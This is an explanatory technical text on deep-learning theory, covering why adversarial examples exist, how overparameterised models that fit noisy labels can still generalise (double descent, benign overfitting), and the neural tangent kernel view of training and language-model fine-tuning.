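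Under this account, an attack designed for one network often fools another because both learned from similar data and so rely on the same faint patterns. The account is also compatible with much of Goodfellow's argument, since a network that adds up thousands of faint patterns is vulnerable to thousands of faint changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from any truly useful features alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't depend on non-robust features.

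Research from 2025 and 2026 looks inside the network for the cause of adversarial examples. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If 1,000 features each overlap by 0.1 with the direction for "cat", raising each of them by 0.01 raises the reading for "cat" by 1. This is Goodfellow's sum with features in place of pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis present evidence that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and suggest that it might be the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a more limited conclusion. In small networks where the experimenters could control the amount of overlap, superposition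 was sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this idea with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis had found that training on adversarial examples reduces superposition. Elimadi attributes this to the network abandoning its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and less need for overlap. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. These bugs don't come from patterns in the data, so there is little reason to expect them to fool a separately trained network.

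## Why a perfect fit to the training data need not ruin prediction

With enough neurons, a ReLU network can fit every training example exactly, including mislabeled ones. Deep networks that do this often predict well, even though classical statistics gives good reasons to expect them to predict badly. A linear regression with more weights than examples can also fit its training data perfectly and predict well, and mathematicians can prove when it does.

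### The classical expectation

When the estate agent added a fourth coefficient to the regression on four flats, the regression fitted the effects of haggling as well as the underlying prices. Statistical learning theory has a theorem that formalises the worry that such a flexible model will predict badly. The theory measures a model's capacity by the largest number of points the model can split into two groups in every possible way by varying its weights. Straight lines can split three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row. They cannot do this for any set of four points. XOR, for example, is a split of a square's corners that no straight line can make. Straight lines therefore have a capacity of three.

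Suppose a class has capacity d and there are n training examples. Then, with high probability, the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most roughly

√(d × log n / n)

whichever function in the class the training picks. For d = 3 and n = 10,000 this is about 0.05. If the capacity is as large as n, the limit is above 1, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing.

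According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), it follows from this theory that anyone who wants a guarantee of a small gap between training and test error should choose a simple class of models, though not one so simple that even its best member predicts badly. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a class with too much capacity, but it doesn't show that models from that class will predict badly. Textbooks often claim more than the theorem supports. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a standard one by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which warns that a model with no error on its training examples has overfitted and will usually predict new ones badly.

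### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether image networks generalise because their capacity is limited. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". They left everything else unchanged, including the learning rate.

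| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

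The networks trained on random labels classified new photographs no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy, but they had memorised the training set almost perfectly. Memorising the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure random noise, and started to do so sooner than with randomly labelled real photographs. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger version of Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

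A network needs few weights to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples with d inputs each. They use d weights to form a weighted sum of the inputs that gives every example a different number. They then order the examples by that number and place the corner of one ReLU neuron just before each example. Each neuron affects only the examples after its corner, so its output weight can be chosen to get the next example right without changing the results for earlier ones. The n corners and n output weights account for the other 2n. For CIFAR-10 the total is 103,072, less than a tenth of the number of parameters in any network in the table.

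These results rule out any explanation of the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the network and the training algorithm. Such an explanation would imply the same gap for true and random labels. Inception had the same architecture, number of weights and training algorithm in both runs, but its gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation must also involve how the labels relate to the images.

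Regularisation, the classical remedy for excess capacity, doesn't explain why the networks predict well. The table shows results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the photographs. Adding both raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. Fitting the noisy labels perfectly probably made the predictions worse, although some of the rise must come from having fewer correct labels to learn from. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt a network that later trained on new photographs, so the network had learned something about the images themselves.

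These networks are old, and Wilson notes that many large language models are not overparameterised, so not all of today's models fit their training data perfectly. The experiment is still useful for testing theories, because any theory that predicts good generalisation for a network trained on random labels must be wrong.

### Regressions that fit every label

Linear models can also fit every training label and predict well. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples:

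prediction for x = α₁ × k(x₁, x) + … + αₙ × k(xₙ, x)

The kernel k is a fixed measure of similarity. Here it is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for two identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. The model is still a weighted sum, with one coefficient for each training example, so fitting all n training examples exactly means solving n linear equations for n unknowns, with no gradual training.

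On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the computer needed 30 gigabytes to store the similarities and under three minutes to solve the equations. The solution fitted every training label and misclassified 1.2% of the test digits. After a standard wavelet transform of the images, the error fell to 0.6%. Regularisation improved neither error rate.

On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the kernel regression on raw pixels had a test error of 46%, about the same as the MLPs in the table. When Zhang and colleagues passed the photographs through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters before the regression, the error dropped to 17%. Regularisation lowered it to 15%, close to the 14% of the fully trained Inception network without regularisation. All the unregularised regressions fitted the training labels exactly, so the drop from 46% to 17% came with a change in the inputs, not in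 the quality of the fit.

### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

A regression with more weights than examples has infinitely many exact fits, and they make different predictions. For example, a regression with two weights and no constant term fits the single training example x = (1, 2), y = 5 exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy this equation.

Gradient descent from zero picks one of them. The gradient of the squared error is

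2 × (prediction − 5) × (1, 2)

so every step adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and the remaining error halves each time. The weights never leave the line through zero and (1, 2). The only point on that line that fits the example is (1, 2) itself, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

This is also the shortest exact fit. Any other exact fit is (1, 2) plus a vector v that leaves the prediction unchanged, so v is at right angles to (1, 2). By Pythagoras, the squared length of the sum is 5 plus the squared length of v. For example, (3, 1) is (1, 2) + (2, −1), and its squared length is 5 + 5 = 10.

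The same argument works with many examples. If the matrix X has one example per row, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the rows to the weights. Starting from zero, the weights always have the form w = Xᵀα, with one coefficient in α for each example. An exact fit requires Xw = y, so

XXᵀα = y

If no row of X is a combination of the others, exactly one weighted sum of the training examples fits the data exactly. Any other exact fit adds a vector v with Xv = 0. This vector is at right angles to every example, so adding it makes the weights longer. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give it as a standard result that gradient descent starting from zero reaches the shortest, or minimum-norm, solution, provided that the learning rate is small enough for the steps to converge. The matrix XXᵀ contains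 only products between pairs of examples. Replacing those products with kernel similarities gives kernel regression, so Zhang's models were minimum-norm solutions too.

The final weights depend on the starting point. From (2, −1), the same steps would lead to (3, 1), because they don't change the part of the weights at right angles to the training example. With fixed features, gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to where it starts. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* also shows this for networks whose bends stay in place.

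The algorithm produces short weights as a side effect, without being designed to. This implicit bias amounts to assuming that directions with no training data don't affect the output. For a new input (2, −1), the minimum-norm weights (1, 2) predict 0, while (3, 1) predict 5, and the training example doesn't determine which is right.

That assumption also depends on the units. If someone records the second input in units ten times smaller, the example becomes (1, 20) and the minimum-norm weights become about (0.012, 0.249). The first input's contribution to the prediction of 5 falls from 1 to about 0.012. A change of units makes no difference to the predictions of an ordinary regression with more examples than weights, but here it changes how much the model relies on each input.

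A small norm is a poor predictor of accuracy across different models. In Zhang's MNIST regressions, a wavelet transform increased the solution's norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error can fall, then rise, then fall again once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent in 2018 and found it in neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees. Wilson traces the pattern back to at least 1989, in work by Opper and colleagues.

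Hastie and colleagues calculated the curve for linear regression. In their simplest case the inputs are independent and equally scaled, and the number of weights and the number of examples are both large. Let g be the number of weights per training example, s the variance of the noise in the answers, and r the signal strength, which is the squared length of the true weights. The excess error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the right answer without noise:

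s × g / (1 − g) for g below 1

r × (1 − 1/g) + s / (g − 1) for g above 1

With s = 1 and r = 4, this gives:

| Weights per example (g) | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

The peak comes from the noise. With as many weights as examples, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it must fit the noise too, even if that takes extreme weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The right answers are 2 and 2.1, but noise raises the second to 2.6. The only weights that fit both are (−4, 6), which are far from the true weights because two almost identical inputs must produce quite different outputs.

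A third, irrelevant input can repair this. If it is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the minimum-norm weights are about (0.98, 1.02, 0.50). The first two are nearly correct, and the third fits the noise of 0.5. However, the prediction for every new example with a 1 in the third input will be off by about 0.5. More irrelevant inputs reduce this error. Suppose there are 100 of them, each randomly +1 or −1, and the noise is spread equally across their weights. Each weight then has size 0.005. On a new example their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.05.

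The same spreading weakens the signal. When g is 5, the training examples cover only a fifth of the directions in which the weights could point, and gradient descent leaves the weights at zero in the rest. Gradient descent therefore misses four fifths of the signal on average, which accounts for the 3.2 in the table.

In this example, the small model has a lower error than any model in the second descent, so double descent alone does not justify using a large model. The lowest error for any g above 1 is 3, at g = 2, compared with 1 at g = 0.5, and values of g below 0.5 give even lower errors. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 4, so the regression with five weights per example does only slightly better than that.

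Hastie and colleagues changed the assumptions to find cases where a large model predicts best. The formula above applies when even the smallest model includes every relevant input. If the extra columns add missing information, they can reduce both kinds of error. In one version, the share of the signal missing from the columns is 1/(1 + g). With the same noise and total signal as before, the excess error is 6.3 at g = 0.5, 5 at g = 2 and 3.75 at g = 5. The large model now has the lowest error, though it is still only a little better than predicting zero.

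Larger models do much better when many inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. An estate agent can't measure how desirable a street is, but might have hundreds of rough indicators, such as school results and the number of cafés. Each new indicator is another measurement of the same thing, so the noise averages out. In a mathematical model of this situation, the error keeps falling as inputs are added beyond the point of exact fit, and it is lowest when there are a huge number of them.

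The peak also depends on the absence of regularisation. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, to the loss. As λ shrinks to zero, its solution approaches the minimum-norm fit, hence the word "ridgeless" in the paper's title. For equally scaled inputs, ridge regression with the best λ predicts better than the minimum-norm fit at every value of g, so fitting the noise is never the best choice. But when the inputs are many noisy measurements of a few factors, the best λ approaches zero as the model becomes very large.

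### When fitting noise is almost harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, 2019) worked out when a minimum-norm regression can fit noisy answers exactly and still predict almost as well as the true weights. Whether this "benign overfitting" occurs depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread across directions, which are combinations of inputs such as "large and close to the station".

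Let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on be the variances along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest, scaled so that λ₁ = 1. Two quantities then count how many directions effectively remain after the top k:

r(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both quantities equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. This separates the important directions from the long tail of minor ones. Overfitting is benign if three ratios approach zero as n grows:

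- r(0)/n, so the total variance is small compared with the number of examples, and the fit doesn't lose much of the signal
- k*/n, so there are few important directions compared with the number of examples
- n/R(k*), so there are far more minor directions than examples, with variances even enough to share the noise

Up to constant factors, the noise adds s × (k*/n + n/R(k*)) to the error. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.001. Then r(0) is 110, k* is 10 (if the constant is below 100) and R(10) is 100,000, so the three ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01. The regression learns the signal mostly from the 10 large directions and fits the noise using the 100,000 small ones, where it hardly affects predictions. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) describes this as spreading the cost of overfitting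 evenly over many directions.

Equally scaled inputs fail the first condition because r(0) equals the number of inputs, p, which is larger than n whenever there are more weights than examples. This is why the large models in the double-descent table lost so much signal. Protecting the signal and diluting the noise at the same time requires a few strong directions and very many weak ones.

Benign overfitting is rare when the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. If the variances fall roughly as 1/k, they must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite, and a steeper power of k prevents benign overfitting. It occurs much more easily when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues show that even when the original variances shrink exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every input can be enough,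 as long as the noise is neither too large nor exponentially small.

Their proof requires inputs built from independent components, a condition that fails even for very wide networks that behave almost like linear models. They call extending the result to deep networks an important open problem.

### Wilson's polynomial

Wilson argues that none of this should seem mysterious, and uses a polynomial to make the point. A polynomial of order 150 has 151 coefficients and is a linear regression on the columns 1, x, x², up to x¹⁵⁰. Students usually meet such polynomials as a warning, because they can pass through every data point and swing wildly in between. Wilson keeps all the coefficients but penalises the higher ones more heavily, for example with

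loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ × wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. Wilson also gives the misfit so much weight that the model must fit the data almost exactly. The polynomial then uses the low powers where they are enough and brings in higher ones only as needed. In Wilson's plots it follows both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, and it also fits pure noise perfectly. So it reproduces the main result of the random-label experiment in a model that anyone can write on one line.

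The effect of the penalty is visible even with a single data point. Suppose the polynomial has 151 coefficients and must fit y = 3 at x = 1 with zero training error, so its coefficients must add up to 3. If all coefficients carry the same penalty, each becomes 3/151, or about 0.02, and the curve predicts 0.2 at x = 0.9 and about 350,000 at x = 1.1. If the penalty doubles with each power, the coefficients are 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, and the curve predicts 2.7 at x = 0.9 and 3.3 at x = 1.1.

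Doubling the penalty with each power has the same effect as shrinking the columns for the higher powers and then taking the minimum-norm solution. This is the same kind of rescaling as the earlier change in an input's units. In Bartlett's terms, it makes the low powers strong directions and the high powers weak ones.

In another test, Wilson compared polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with the growing penalty on three kinds of data, using training sets of different sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both others in every case. It matched the order-2 polynomial when data were scarce and the unpenalised order-15 polynomial when data were plentiful. Wilson concludes that a model can be as flexible as one likes, provided that it is biased towards simple solutions. He calls this a soft inductive bias.

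The polynomial example is convincing evidence that a perfect fit need not ruin prediction. It explains less about deep networks, because a person chose the polynomial's penalty to favor smooth curves, knowing that such curves are common. Nobody wrote an equivalent preference into a network, and Wilson accepts that researchers are only beginning to understand how size and other factors create one.

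Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple". The classical theorem connects good generalisation to a simple class of models, whereas the newer explanations apply the word to an individual model with a small norm or a short description. In their view, no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to generalisation, so calling such a model simple assumes a connection that has not been proved. Wilson disagrees, citing bounds based on how far a trained model can be compressed. The objection is consistent with the results above, at least for the minimum norm. Bartlett's theorem guarantees good predictions only when the variances of the inputs have the right pattern, and a small norm does not guarantee them without that pattern.

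### The columns stay fixed

In all these regressions, someone chose the columns before fitting began. The powers of x, the Gaussian similarities and the random filters don't change in response to the labels, and training only sets the weight of each. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the features in their models are "not learned, but observed", and that learning them could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

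Like a linear regression, a neural network ends in a weighted sum, but training also changes the hidden layers that compute the features being summed. In Wilson's notation, a regression with fixed features is w · φ(x), while a network is w · φ(x, v), where v is the weights in the earlier layers. The theorems of Hastie and Bartlett describe what happens to w for a given φ. They don't predict which φ training will produce, though changing φ alone cut the test error from 46% to 17% in the CIFAR-10 regressions.

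## When a network trains like a linear regression

Under some conditions, training barely changes a network's features, and the network behaves like a linear regression with fixed columns. The theorems about exact fits and minimum-norm solutions then apply to it. The columns are the rates at which the output responds to each weight, not the activations of the last hidden layer.

### Linear in the inputs, linear in the weights

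"Linear" can describe how a model's output depends on its inputs or how it depends on its weights. The estate agent's regression is linear in both. Wilson's polynomial is linear in its coefficients but curved in x. A stack of layers without bends is linear in its inputs but not in its weights, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. For example, doubling every weight in a two-layer stack without biases quadruples the output. Linearity in the weights matters more for training because it makes the squared error a simple bowl, however curved the model is in its inputs.

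The smallest stack of this kind has two weights:

f(x) = a × b × x

Start with a = b = 1, so the slope ab is 1. A small change in either weight changes the slope by about the same amount, which gives the linear estimate

slope ≈ 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1)

If both weights move to 1.01, the true slope is 1.0201 and the estimate is 1.02. If both move to 2, the true slope is 4 and the estimate is 3. The estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, which is 0.0001 in the first case and 1 in the second.

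### The regression on gradients

The same estimate works for a network of any size. If θ is the list of all its weights and θ₀ their starting values, then close to the start

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, with one entry per weight. (Saliency maps use the gradient with respect to the inputs instead.) The right-hand side is called the linearised network. Fitting it is a regression whose columns are the entries of g(x), fixed at their initial values, and whose coefficients are the changes in the weights. The target is the untrained network's error, y − f(x; θ₀). A network with a million weights therefore gives a regression with a million columns. Because g(x) still contains the bends, the linearised network can be as curved in its inputs as the original.

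For the two-weight model, both columns equal x. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 4, the starting prediction is 1, so the changes to the two weights must add up to 3. Gradient descent reaches the shortest solution, 1.5 each. The linearised model therefore fits the example with a = b = 2.5, while the real network fits it with a = b = 2. Neither set of weights fits the example in the other model, because the real network has a slope of 6.25 at a = b = 2.5 and the linearised model has a slope of 3 at a = b = 2.

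Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave a name to the similarity measure that comes with these columns. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, of two inputs is

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other. After a small step on the example (x, y) with squared error, the prediction at x′ changes by about

learning rate × 2 × (y − f(x)) × K(x, x′)

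In the two-weight model, K(1, 3) is 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the example above should raise the prediction at x′ = 3 by 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 0.36. The step moves both weights to 1.06, and the true increase is 0.37.

A real network's NTK changes as its weights change. For the two-weight model, the NTK is (a² + b²) × x × x′, which grows from 2xx′ at the start to 8xx′ when both weights reach 2. A linearised network's NTK stays the same during training. Training a linearised network on squared error with small steps amounts to the kernel regression that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, with the NTK in place of the Gaussian similarity.

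### Why very wide networks barely move

Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant during training when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. In that limit, the kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the spread of its random starting weights. Their proof uses the standard scaling, which divides each neuron's weighted sum by the square root of the number of terms so that the sums neither grow without bound nor shrink to zero as the layers widen.

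A row of n copies of the two-weight model shows why width has this effect:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) × x / √n

Let every weight start at +1 or −1, in a mixture that makes the slope 1. To raise the slope to 4, move every weight the same distance in whichever direction helps:

| Pairs of weights (n) | Distance each weight moves | True slope | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
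| 100 | 0.149 | 4 | 3.978 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 4 | 3.9998 |

Each weight has less influence in a wider network, but so many weights change together that each needs to move only about 1/√n as far. The linear estimate omits the products of these changes, which become tiny and mostly cancel because some are positive and some negative. Jacot and colleagues describe the same pattern in deep networks, where the change in any single activation shrinks with width but the changes add up to a significant effect. Simon and colleagues point out that a network whose activations hardly change cannot learn new features.

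### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour lazy training and showed that it doesn't require a wide network. Almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and a large enough constant multiplies it, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. For squared error, they give a criterion. Training is lazy if

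(distance from starting output to target) × (size of second derivatives) / (size of first derivatives)²

is far below 1. For the two-weight model with a target slope of 4, this is 3 × 1 / 2 = 1.5. If the model is 100 × (ab − 1) × x and must reach a slope of 3, it is 3 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.015. Both weights then need to move only to 1.015, and the linear estimate of the slope is 2.978.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment of Chizat's that shows the difference. A "student" network with 200 neurons learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons and two inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student trains in the rich regime, and its weights grow considerably and gather around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move from their random starting positions.

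In their original version, Chizat and colleagues made training lazier by enlarging the starting weights. With 100 inputs, 1,000 training examples and 50 neurons, the student network's error on new data rose as the starting weights grew, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model. The task favours rich training because the right answers depend on only three directions, which are almost all the network needs to learn.

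Engineers can also keep a very wide network rich by dividing its output by n instead of √n. Each weight in the row of pairs then has to move a distance that doesn't shrink as n grows. So infinitely wide networks can learn features, and Jacot's result applies to one way of scaling them up.

### What the linearised theory predicts

For a lazy network, the theory describes the whole course of training. The kernel splits the error into independent components, each with a strength λ, and after training time t a fraction e^(−λt) of each component remains. At t = 5, a component with strength 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size, while one with strength 0.01 is still at 95%. For typical architectures and data, the strong components tend to be broad, simple patterns, so the network learns those before the fine detail. Jacot and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early, before the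 network fits the noise in the weak components. The architecture and the data thus produce the kind of preference for simple curves that Wilson had to write into the polynomial by hand.

According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can also accurately predict the average test error of a kernel regression, using formulas based on the kernel's components and the structure of the data. These formulas also reproduce double descent.

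*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) ranked tasks by how well their correct answers aligned with the NTK at the start of training. This ranking was a good predictor of how hard the tasks were for deep networks to learn, even when the networks weren't lazy.

When data are scarce, the kernel can be more accurate than the network. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared the NTK of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) with ResNet-34, a trained convolutional network, on small samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training photographs, the kernel reached 36.57% accuracy and ResNet reached 33.15%. With 1,280, ResNet could be more accurate.

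### Where real networks do better

Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and lazy training on the full CIFAR-10 training set. A wide ResNet reached 91.0% test accuracy when trained in the ordinary way, but only 56.7% when forced to train lazily. For VGG-11, another image network, the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. The lazy results understate how well linearised networks can predict, because these networks failed to fit even their training data, classifying only 55% and 61% of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a badly conditioned regression, in which gradient descent makes very slow progress in some directions.

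Solving the kernel regression directly avoids that problem. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) reached 77% this way, about six points below the matching finite network. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues reached 91.2% by expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the photographs. The expanded set had a million images and a trillion pairwise similarities, so they had to spread the work over many graphics processors.

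Since enough data and computing power can close a gap in accuracy, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how fast each method improves with more data. Their task was to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. The test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples:

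| Method | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| NTK of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network still outperformed its kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the learning rate and the optimiser. They used Jacot's scaling, under which a wide enough network must behave like its kernel, so extra width should eventually increase the error. With a fixed amount of data, the network's error did first fall with width and then rise towards the kernel's. The practical networks they studied were far from the lazy limit, which requires a width much greater than the number of training examples.

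Mathematicians have proved that the gap can be much larger when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) summarises the result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The NTK does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to low-dimensional structure, because it treats every direction alike. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the answer is the cube of one weighted sum of them. A general cubic in 100 inputs has 171,700 third-degree coefficients, and the kernel cannot exploit the fact that one direction determines them all. A network can turn its neurons towards that direction, which takes only 100 numbers to specify.

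These theorems don't settle how much feature learning matters in practice, because real photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere and a convolutional kernel does not treat all directions alike. In an article in Communications of the ACM, Mikhail Belkin, one of the discoverers of double descent, similarly objected that a proof that networks can compute things kernels can't does not show that real networks do. Andrea Montanari, a co-author of the double-descent calculations for regression, suspected that both the linear part and feature learning contribute to networks' success. The results of Vyas and colleagues favour Montanari's view, at least for images, because they come from ordinary training on realistic pictures.

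### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a huge body of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset. Lazy training is plausible here because a good starting point may need only small changes.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared kernel regression with fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression with the model's own neural tangent kernel (NTK) achieved at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. For film reviews with 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 89.2% and fine-tuning 89.7%. For sorting questions by type, the scores were 77.8% and 93.2%.

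The kernel's performance depended on how the task was worded. Adding a phrase such as "It was" and a blank to a review turns classifying it into a choice between "great" and "terrible", which is close to what the model did in its original training. On tasks where the kernel was only 3 points behind with such a prompt, it was up to 16 points behind without one. The prompt for sorting questions was just a colon, which may be why the kernel did badly on that task.

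Fine-tuning can be non-linear even when a kernel solves the task. In the two-weight example, the linearised model fitted the data perfectly, but with different weights from the real network's. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula and checked that the kernel had not changed much. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests, although the linear formula had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that real fine-tuned models performed better than the linear formula at the same weights, a gap it called the "non-linear advantage". Training the linearised model directly removed most of this gap, just as moving both weights from 2 to 2.5 corrects the linearised fit in the two-weight example.

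Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used the NTK to follow fine-tuning one step at a time. Their formula for a single step multiplies together the error on the training example, the kernel between that example and another, and a term for the model's current probabilities. The formula explains why a long run of one common method of training on human preferences can make even the desired responses less likely. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response shifts probability towards whatever output is already most likely.

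Simon and colleagues cite this work, along with Malladi's, as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. But a formula for one small step holds for any smooth network, lazy or not. In the two-weight model, both weights can grow from 1 to 2 in a hundred small steps, each almost perfectly linear, while the kernel quadruples. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays fairly stable, a weaker condition than a constant kernel.

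Later measurements on larger models support that weaker condition. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the NTK of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The kernel's cosine similarity to its starting value stayed above 0.99, although its size changed. Cosine similarity ignores size, so the two-weight model would have a cosine similarity of 1 even as its kernel quadrupled. Wang and colleagues used the kernel's stable pattern to pick general training examples for medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks, which raised Llama3-8B's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 from the specialist data alone.

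Some papers test the linear formula itself. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) changed one layer of Qwen3-4B along the gradient for 100 facts. The linear formula closely predicted how the target word's score changed for steps up to 0.01 in length, but failed for very large steps. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports linear-approximation errors of 0.018 or less on two tasks for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

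Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and compared its outputs with those of its linearised version. These are their results for film reviews:

| Penalty strength | Distance weights moved | Gap between outputs | Accuracy |
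|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 cut the distance by a factor of 7.5 with almost no loss of accuracy, so this task doesn't require the weights to move far. But the gap between the outputs shrank by only about a sixth, and weaker penalties made it larger. These results modestly support the paper's title.

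*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "linear" in another sense. It found that during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, most weights move along nearly straight lines over time. The pattern was much weaker in supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. A straight path can still be too long for the linear formula to be accurate, like the path from 1 to 2 in the two-weight model.

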